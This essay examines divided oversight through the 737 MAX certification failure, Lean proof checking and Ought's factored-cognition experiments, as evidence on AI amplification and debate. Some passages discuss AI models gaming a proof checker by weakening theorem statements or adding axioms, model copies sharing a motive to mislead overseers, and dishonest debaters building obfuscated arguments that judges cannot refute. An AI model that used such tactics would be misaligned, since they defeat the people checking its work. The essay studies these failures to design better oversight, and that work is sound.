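These facts fit three explanations: the division of oversight left no one responsible for an important connection, commercial pressure corrupted the checks, or the FAA lacked the expertise to understand what it was approving.

Two reviews that disagreed about much else both found evidence that oversight had been divided badly. The Special Committee strongly defended the certification system, and every expert it asked thought that applying for an entirely new certificate would not have made the plane safer. But it acknowledged that communication had sometimes been fragmented and that nobody had been required to assess the risk of the whole. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments. Both reviews concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed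 the Changed Product Rule. If they did, the rule was partly at fault, because they followed it and still missed the connection between the sensor and the tail.

An FAA team came close to asking about such connections when it raised the concern that the many small differences between the MAX and the older 737 might together require more pilot training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering cumulative effects and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted that answer in January 2016.

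Boeing's engineers also had an honest reason to think that MCAS needed little attention, since a military tanker based on the 767 already used a system of the same name. This was good evidence that the idea worked but poor evidence that the MAX's version was safe, because the tanker's version compared two sensors and the MAX's did not.

MCAS was not especially difficult to fix. The FAA (2022) identified three safety issues with the original version: it relied on one sensor, gave repeated commands and could move the stabilizer too far. The new version compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and leaves the pilot enough control to pull the nose up. The review team believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design before the crashes.

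### Pressure on the people who checked

There is also strong evidence of bad incentives. Boeing was competing with Airbus and had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if its pilots did need that training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed. The pressure to avoid training was therefore one reason the information about MCAS was scattered.

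In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures also required these employees to try to settle problems inside the company before going to the FAA. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that the structure of their unit did not make them independent enough.

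It can be hard to tell whether oversight failed because of how the work was divided or because of people's incentives, as the case of Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, shows. In March 2016 he asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. That November he saw MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Nobody had told him that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, which was a failure in how the work was divided. He then did not correct what he had told the FAA, which looks more like a failure of incentives. His lawyers said that he had been describing a faulty simulator, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. Boeing had already admitted, in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA.

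Before that settlement, Boeing had responded to the inspector general's criticism by saying it was committed to transparency with the FAA, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). Two senior Republicans on the House committee were less critical than its Democratic staff. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, they said the FAA had followed its process and based its decisions on assumptions that it now had to re-examine. That fairly describes the four-second rule, but it doesn't explain why Boeing kept the ten-second test to itself. Some of the pressure apparently continued after the crashes. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later reported that, while the FAA was recertifying the plane, Boeing had improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of how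 fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### Too few experts at the regulator

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 24 engineers for five families of airliner. Each Boeing programme had two technical staff, some of them new to the work. The FAA also employed very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people use and misuse equipment, and nobody designed a human-factors test for MCAS.

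This shortage probably made the FAA slower to ask for missing information, but there is less evidence that its staff lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. The review team thought that if technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a way the rules did not cover. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilot's controls.

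Hiring more FAA engineers might help less than it seems. The Special Committee argued that people who leave industry for the regulator gradually lose touch with new technology, which is one reason to use the manufacturer's experts. Shepardson (2021) reported in *U.S. audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX* that the FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and said it had already made substantial progress on reform.

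### What honest checkers would still have missed

If everyone at Boeing had been candid and unhurried, the FAA would probably have heard about the ten-second test, and the pilots' manual might have described MCAS. But the review would still have left out the sensors, and FAA guidance would still have assumed a four-second response. Engineers who sincerely believed high speed was the worst case would still not have updated the safety assessment beyond Revision C.

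Iterated amplification is meant to resemble this version of events. The copies of a model that answer H's subquestions have no salaries or aircraft sales to protect, so they should have less reason to hide bad news. But they are copies of the system being trained, so if that system has learned to mislead people, they may share its motive, much as Boeing's checkers worked for the company they were checking.

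Truthful answers don't make up for a badly divided question, because H could get them about both the sensor and MCAS and still have to ask how the two interact. The old division of checks had been reasonable while the sensor and the stabilizer were nearly decomposable. The low-speed version of MCAS linked them, but the division stayed the same. In a tree of subquestions, someone would need to reconsider the split whenever the system under review changes, even if every answer so far is true.

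### The safety record of the same system

The system that approved the MAX had also approved the airliners that made US aviation very safe. The Special Committee reports that deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019. This comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it was, because 1996 was a terrible year that included the loss of TWA Flight 800, and because the figures exclude both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, but aircraft certification had little to do with it.

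Airliners worldwide had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights in the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The MAX had two in well under a million flights, at least five times the average rate. A system can therefore do well overall while missing a flaw that makes one new design far more dangerous than others.

This record is good evidence that divided oversight can work, but certification is only partly responsible for it. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and accident investigators catch or correct many of certification's mistakes. From 2013 to 2017 the FAA issued 1,809 airworthiness directives, about one a day, ordering owners to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft and parts already in use. Most new airliners are also based on older designs, whose millions of hours in service have shown where the important interactions are.

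Even this feedback can be too slow. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian crash happened about three months after that estimate.

### Returning authority to Boeing

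In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses both the incentives and some of the missing information. It requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts for the agency inside a manufacturer, and it prohibits the manufacturer from interfering with them. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

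An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganizing its unit. Managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The FAA's best-known decisions since then concern airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The agency stopped letting Boeing issue them for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 after production defects. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, FAA officials tried to return this authority in 2023, but the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so. The effort stopped after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. The failure was in production rather than design, because workers had not replaced the bolts that held the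 panel.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf for three years. Starting that September, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the certificates for some MAX and 787 planes in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) says that over eight months the production quality findings were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. In July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing them for all new MAXs and 787s.

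Alternating inspectors by week is a sensible way to test whether an inspector's employer affects the result. But both groups could have missed the same defects, and Boeing knew which weeks its own inspectors were working. The comparison also doesn't cover design flaws like the one in MCAS, which even a perfectly built MAX would have had.

The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations as still open. One is to revise the Changed Product Rule to cover the integration of new technology into older aircraft. The other is to set clear procedures for the FAA group that evaluates pilot training, including its role in certification.

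## Mathematical proofs checked piece by piece

Mathematics is probably the best case for dividing oversight. Mathematicians break a long proof into lemmas, which are smaller results with their own proofs. A checker can judge one lemma without reading the proofs of the others. If every lemma is correct, and so is the argument that joins them, the theorem is true. The people who certified the 737 MAX had no such guarantee, because they could check each part correctly and still miss how the parts interacted.

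### Why correct lemmas make a correct theorem

Three people working separately could prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One proves that n³ − n is always even, another that it is always divisible by 3, and the third that any number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. Anyone who accepts these lemmas must accept the claim, even without knowing how the lemmas were proved.

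The last lemma states that the parts together imply the theorem, and it needs a proof like the others. Suppose somebody wanted to show that a number is divisible by 8 and split the job into showing that it is divisible by 2 and by 4. The last lemma would be false, since 12 is divisible by both 2 and 4 but not by 8. Nobody could prove it, so people would discover the bad split before relying on it. By contrast, Boeing and the FAA never had to prove that their 93 certification plans covered everything that could go wrong with the plane.

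A lemma's statement is the only connection between its proof and the rest of the argument. Any condition the lemma depends on has to appear in the statement, so two lemmas can't interact in a way that neither statement mentions. Published proofs only approximate this. Authors skip steps they consider obvious and leave some conditions unstated, and referees fill the gaps from their own understanding. Proof assistants are programs that remove these gaps by accepting only proofs written out in full in a formal language.

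### A checker with no insight

Lean is the proof assistant mathematicians have adopted most widely. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean's programming language, and a large body of software translates them into a much simpler one. A small program, the kernel, then checks each step of the translated proof against fixed rules of logic. The check is the same whether the steps come from a professor, a search program or an AI model.

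The kernel has no mathematical insight, but it can catch a false step in a proof that no human could have found. In this case, a weak checker can supervise a much stronger system, as amplification requires.

Volunteers in the project that Bolan and colleagues describe proved 597,582 statements directly. Human referees who judged each one with 99.99% accuracy would still have made about 60 mistakes. The kernel's errors are fully correlated because one program checks everything, but this lets people concentrate on getting one small program right. Still, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a group that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, mentions a bug in Lean that could have let a false theorem through. Programmers have therefore written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan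 Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

A large project usually starts with a blueprint, a document in ordinary language that lists the definitions and lemmas, sketches the proofs and records which results depend on which. A volunteer can pick a lemma and prove it before the lemmas it relies on are proved, as long as their statements are fixed. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician in charge to a program manager who sets the architecture while people around the world fill in the missing parts. The manager needn't trust any of them, because Lean rejects a wrong proof no matter who wrote it.

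### The proof that referees could not finish checking

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the share that a grocer's pyramid of oranges fills. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales proved it in 1998 with a long written argument and extensive computer calculation. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the referees checked many individual claims, found them essentially correct and became strongly convinced that the approach worked, but couldn't reliably check every step. The full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification.

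By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to check the entire proof by computer. The team split the proof into the written argument and three bodies of calculation: nearly a thousand inequalities, a list of every graph that could describe a counterexample, and tens of thousands of smaller problems whose solutions rule those graphs out. They used HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of a few hundred lines, to check a theorem joining the parts, which states that Kepler was right if the inequalities hold and the list of graphs is complete. The people working on the inequalities and the graphs therefore knew exactly what they had to prove.

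Dividing up the proof required people who understood all of it. Hales wrote a new version with chapters as independent as possible and long arguments broken into short lemmas, and the team revised this blueprint as they ran into problems. They also corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious error they found was in the hardest part of the original text. The referees had been right about the approach, but they had no practical way to find all the errors.

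The team also had to check that the parts fit together. One group had defined a planar graph by a procedure for drawing it and another by a formula, so somebody had to prove how the two definitions were related. The team divided the inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces to run on many processors. They then combined the results in a modified version of HOL Light, which accepted a piece only if its definitions and axioms matched exactly, and they confirmed that no piece was missing.

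The list of graphs was checked in Isabelle, a different proof assistant from HOL Light, so someone had to translate the statement into HOL Light by hand. Hales and colleagues consider this translation the project's greatest vulnerability to error, although it required no mathematical reasoning.

### Twenty-two million small questions

The mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in 2024 to explore how a large group of people could work on one problem if Lean checked their contributions. The participants studied operations that combine two things into a third, as addition does, to find out which laws about them imply which others. For example, the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law, because averaging obeys only the first. The average of two numbers is the same in either order, but averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1, while averaging the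 two zeros first and then averaging the result with 4 gives 2.

The project addressed this question for every pair of the 4,694 simplest laws, in both directions. Volunteers claimed tasks online, and software prevented two people from holding the same one. Earlier mass collaborations in mathematics relied on human moderators to review contributions, which would not have worked here.

| | Flyspeck | Equational Theories Project |
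|---|---|---|
| People | 22 authors | More than 50 contributors |
| Time | January 2003 to August 2014 | September 2024 to April 2025 |
| Goal | One theorem | 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions |
| Main pieces | The written proof, over 23,000 inequalities, 18,762 graphs and 43,078 linear programs | 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations |
| Hardest piece | Inequalities that took about 5,000 processor-hours to check | One refutation that took months and over 4,000 lines of Lean |

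The difference in speed is weak evidence of which team divided its work better. Tao's group chose a problem that was already divided, and most of it was easy: 524 small multiplication tables were enough to settle 13.6 million of the questions. Kepler's conjecture is more like the problems that amplification is meant for, where somebody has to find the pieces first.

Some of the recombination also happened outside Lean. The project derived all 22 million answers from about 600,000 proved statements, using rules such as that if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. Ordinary programs applied these rules, because putting every answer into Lean would have taken too long. The rules are simple, so a mistake is unlikely, but Lean's kernel would not have caught one.

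The volunteers' success is good evidence that people can check pieces in isolation. But because the volunteers discussed their ideas constantly on a chat forum, it is weak evidence that isolated people could have found the proofs.

### Ten thousand agents

AI systems now find proofs on this scale too. In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Its proof shows that under the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a fluid that starts at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time, even if the force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) partly describes how its agents, copies of a model that can act and use tools, divided the work.

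OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem without viscosity in about 50 hours, so OpenAI gave their solution to the Navier–Stokes groups and moved more agents onto the problem. Later it used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

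OpenAI hasn't described how the 10,000 agents divided the problem among themselves. They could read one another's messages, and those working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million. Staff also redirected the agents several times. This process was very different from factored cognition. As in Tao's project, people could check the result in isolated pieces, but the agents didn't find it by working on isolated pieces.

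The AI company Axiom Math has been a little more open about its own agents, which translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. In Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, an Axiom employee says that the company imposed a loose hierarchy and that the agents found tasks they could do in parallel.

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It withdrew three the next day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Xena Project notes that none of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

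Three of the roughly 400 papers without code were withdrawn, which is under 1%, but that rate includes only errors somebody noticed within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain possibly serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

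### Whether it is the right theorem

A kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If a definition is slightly wrong, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Bolan and colleagues say only human review can catch this.

A mismatch can also arise between a written proof and its Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The claim itself was true, and someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the new proof might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

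Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Anders Hansen, one of the three, still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatches therefore don't overturn the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper can't assume Lean has checked it.

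Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which is already impossible in general. This result concerns the worst case. People can still translate particular statements correctly and have ways to check their work.

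One way to check a definition is to prove consequences that should follow from it. The Flyspeck team proved, for example, that squaring their formal square root of a number gives back the number. Another safeguard is to keep the theorem statements in a separate folder, where people can read them, and have a program compare each finished proof with its statement. GasStationManager's *Updates* (2026) describes a template for this and recommends it to anyone who uses AI to write Lean. The Equational Theories Project also ran a tool to check that no contributor, human or AI, had slipped in an extra axiom.

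Mark Adams, who worked on Flyspeck, advised auditors of formal proofs to assume malicious intent instead of arguing that an innocent error is improbable. This seems right for AI-written proofs, because a model that gets credit whenever Lean accepts its code can get credit by exploiting a loophole. Xena Project concludes that a Lean check is an important signal, but that AI-written code needs tests first. By November, nobody had systematically run those tests on OpenAI's manuscripts.

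How much people have to read depends on the statement, and hardly at all on the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read all of them, but the hypothesis is one sentence about where a well-known function equals zero, and mathematicians can check that sentence in an afternoon.

Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is much harder to state. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined about a million lines of Lean to see whether the code matched the problem. The committee accepted the result two weeks after the announcement,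 but its members said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer could check whether the proof was valid, so the committee's difficult task was to decide whether it proved the announced theorem. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. A less expert group might well have approved the weaker theorem, since its proof had passed Lean's checks.

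The mathematician Peter Woit still disputes what OpenAI proved. He points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory, and he says OpenAI's proof is of that kind. Edward Witten, who helped write the description, called the proof a "very important milestone". Woit's objection is about what the description, which is written in English, requires, so more Lean code can't resolve it.

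### What a valid proof leaves out

Lean also can't show whether a theorem matters. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one of those seven had a formal check. A system trained only to produce proofs that a kernel accepts could generate many true theorems that don't matter.

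A proof also doesn't record who had its ideas, so people who accept every line of its Lean code can still disagree about credit. Douglas and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the Yang–Mills proof, which built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In the more serious Navier–Stokes dispute, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

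### How much oversight has this structure

Software comes closest, because a program has exact rules and people can often state precisely what it should do. In *Lean* (2026), a talk from March, Lean's creator de Moura describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Engineers also use formal proofs to check chip designs, and French researchers have used them to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

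Only small parts of the other kinds of oversight can be checked like a mathematical proof. An auditor could prove that a group's accounts follow from its subsidiaries' figures once sales within the group are cancelled out, but no proof could have shown that Wirecard's €1.9 billion was in the bank. The FDA's reviewers had no formal definition of sufficient evidence to apply to aducanumab, and to write one they would first have had to settle their argument about the failed trial.

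Boeing could have proved that MCAS moved the stabilizer exactly as specified, and the planes would still have crashed, because the specification itself was flawed. A more useful proof, such as one showing that the pilot could always recover from a false reading, would have had to state the four-second reaction time as a condition. The proof couldn't have made that condition true, but somebody at the FAA could have read it and asked for the evidence.

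John Wentworth doubts that human organizations are good evidence for amplification, but he concedes that mathematics may divide well. The tasks Christiano and colleagues had in mind contain some mathematics. A city's transit planners could prove that a timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at the same time, but they would still have to guess how many people will ride the trains.

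## Experiments in which people solved or judged problems in pieces

Factored cognition requires people to work on the pieces of a problem as separately as mathematicians can work on lemmas, even when the pieces are less precisely stated than lemmas. None of the organizations described earlier tried this, but a few research groups have, by giving people only minutes to work on a problem or only one piece of it.

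### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought asked programmers to solve puzzles from Project Euler in relay. Project Euler is a website whose problems require some mathematics and a working program. An easy one asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player read the problem, made notes in a shared document, wrote some code and stopped after ten minutes. Then a player who had seen neither the problem nor the earlier work took over, and the relay continued until someone found the answer, which the website could confirm.

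In all, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Their answer to another was off by 0.00000001. The 41 players in the longest chain made substantial progress, but one line of their code set a digit wrongly, and the mistake was still there at the end. By then the program was probably too complicated for a newcomer to find the bug in ten minutes.

Some players spent their whole turn reading a ten-page document. Players did better when someone had left them a job they could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

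John Wentworth and others have since cited the relay as evidence that splitting up hard problems doesn't work, but the results are too limited to show that. Ought's organizers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem, and 48 hours spread over 40 problems averages only 72 minutes each. By Ought's interim count, 15 of the 40 had fewer than five turns, or at most 40 minutes of work. Many of the failures were therefore problems that people had barely started, and some players couldn't have solved them alone either.

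The organizers concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone, and said "probably" because they had made no rigorous comparison. The 41-player chain's performance is harder to excuse, since it used nearly seven hours. But every player in the chain could read the whole problem and all the notes, so the relay tested short turns and handovers more than isolated subquestions.

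### Questions arranged in a tree

Ought built another tool, Mosaic, for the kind of tree that factored cognition describes. By mid-2018 Ought had tried it only informally, with one user at a time. It then ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, from OpenAI and similar organizations. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one question in the tree and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or split it further.

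A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, about twelve times as long. The sessions therefore ended before participants had solved most of the questions. Ought expected participants to learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought the experiments had probably not yet reached the hardest part of factored cognition.

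This overhead is a weak objection to amplification, because copies of a model cost little to run and can work at the same time, and after distillation the model can answer many of the questions lower in the tree in one step. Whether the answers are correct matters much more, and the participants finished too few trees to show that.

The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought planned to replace it with a limit on how much each participant could read and write, about 400 characters for each. It also added "oracles", participants who knew the full background and answered the subquestions that seemed least informative, leaving the interesting ones to the isolated workers. This saves time, but it means that someone who has seen the whole problem decides which parts are easy.

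### Judging one step of an argument

In Ought's next experiment, people judged arguments instead of solving problems, and the data were much better. In the published study (Ought 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or false, using a few subclaims and short quotations that seemed to support them. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

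Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

The study covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 207 steps in total. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the best rule for combining the judgements, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting everything. So the judges caught false arguments without seeing the review, but the method also rejected more than half of the true claims.

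The researchers chose that rule after seeing the data. It was an odd rule that relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step, and passed the step unless that judge thought it less than about 23% likely to be true. Under a more ordinary rule, which passed a step if roughly three-quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than not, nine false claims got through and 12 true ones failed. The result depends so much on the rule because judges disagreed widely about the same step, even in arguments this short.

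Requiring every step to pass also magnifies small errors. The average argument had 4.2 steps. If each step of a true argument independently had an 81% chance of passing, the whole argument would pass about 41% of the time (0.81^4.2), close to the 42% that Ought found. A larger tree with equally reliable judges would reject nearly every true claim. Ought hoped that accuracy would rise with depth, but it was only slightly higher for two-level arguments than for one-level ones (69% against 65%), and the study was too small for that difference to mean much.

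The judges' mistakes show how context was lost. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature. Several remarks elsewhere in the review together made it clear that the activists were older, and that one was a college graduate, but no single 200-character quotation could show this. For eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted, they overlooked that essential evidence was missing. The opposing expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and a quotation can't show that something is absent from the rest of the review.

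Some true claims failed for a related reason. A reviewer can make a film sound good over two paragraphs without ever calling it good, and no single sentence conveys the effect. In Simon's terms, the meaning of such a passage is not "nearly decomposable". Somebody in an HCH tree could have asked how old the activists were, but Ought's judges had only the argument they were given. The study is therefore better evidence about checking a fixed argument than about investigating a question.

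### A flaw that neither side can find

Ought's arguments were small enough for a person to read in full and find the bad step. Experiments on debate revealed a problem with larger arguments that more careful judges wouldn't solve. Debate is a proposal related to amplification in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters keep narrowing their dispute until it concerns one small step.

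In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people played all the roles. The debaters argued about physics problems, including one about icebergs. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they couldn't simply work out the answers themselves.

The researchers fixed several kinds of cheating by changing the rules. For example, a dishonest debater might use a vague word early on and decide later what it had meant. The researchers let the opponent question a teammate of that debater who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, so the cheating would be exposed if the teammate's answer didn't match the later meaning. But they found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find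 the error.

For example, suppose a debater claims 8,633 is a prime number. If it were, dividing 2^8632 by 8,633 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is 7,020, so the opponent knows the claim is false, but this calculation doesn't reveal the factors of 8,633.

If 8,633 isn't prime, it must have a divisor between 2 and 92. The dishonest debater therefore splits the claim that it is prime into seven subclaims: there is no divisor from 2 to 14, none from 15 to 27, and so on up to 92. Each of these splits into 13 single divisions, which a judge can easily check. Of the 91 divisions, 90 come out as the dishonest debater says. The honest debater knows that something is wrong but can only guess where, so following one branch at random has a 1 in 91 chance of finding the error.

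Anyone can try all 91 divisions and find that 89 divides the number. If the number were instead the product of two secret 300-digit primes, a computer could still calculate the remainder quickly, but no published method would let it find a divisor in a reasonable time. Both debaters would know that the argument contained a false step, but neither could identify it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, since a judge might learn that finding divisors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The dishonest arguments in their physics debates were more troubling because they contained no such clue. Debaters can make such arguments with a general method. To defend a false claim, a debater picks a related statement that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both that the statement is true and that the claim follows from it. At least one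 of these assertions must be wrong, but it's hard to tell which. In the version that uses formal logic, ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 statements, only one of which is false.

A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. In two honest physics arguments that the researchers laid out, less than half of the argument tree already had about 30 steps, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Experts are also often justifiably confident for reasons they can't turn into an argument a layperson could check, such as having seen many similar problems.

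Barnes and Christiano think obfuscation may also limit amplification. It can occur there without anyone being dishonest, because the human H might split a question into subquestions that include some the model X can't answer. If X guesses, the resulting tree can look just like a sound one until somebody examines all of it. They concluded that people can trust only arguments small enough to search, or robust enough to stay correct despite a few errors.

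### Arguments that can survive a mistake

Later theory has made that idea of robustness exact. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with ever smaller subclaims until a person judges the last one. The prover earns a reward only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's errors.

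In the example of 8,633, the estimator can give each of the seven ranges a one-in-seven chance of containing the divisor. The prover can gain only by knowing which of these odds are too high or too low, and it doesn't know where the divisor is either. Under the main theorem, an estimator can avoid losing to any dishonest prover, on average over many questions, without vastly more computation. Each claim must be split into only a few parts, because going from five subclaims to ten raises the theorem's bound on the estimator's work about 65,000-fold.

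But an estimator can also defeat a true argument by casting a little doubt on every step. The theorem therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. Suppose that each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

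A smaller ρ also makes checking cheaper. If an argument has three levels of splits like those below, the number of debates needed to catch a lie grows roughly as ρ³:

| What supports a claim at each level | Supporting pieces that must be wrong to overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 papers, with 66 in favour | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | about 60 |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 in favour | 1 of 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
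| A chain of 99 steps, all of them necessary | 1 of 99 | 99 | about 970,000 |

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found simpler rules for the same class of problems. When one side splits a claim, the other may either challenge a subclaim or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate outright. Suppose the debate is over whether most of 99 papers support a claim. If most don't, a debater who says that 66 do must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so an opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. A debater who relies on only 50 papers loses even if all 50 do support the claim, because a single error would overturn the argument.

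Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking for answers. So the restriction to stable arguments isn't just a weakness of one design.

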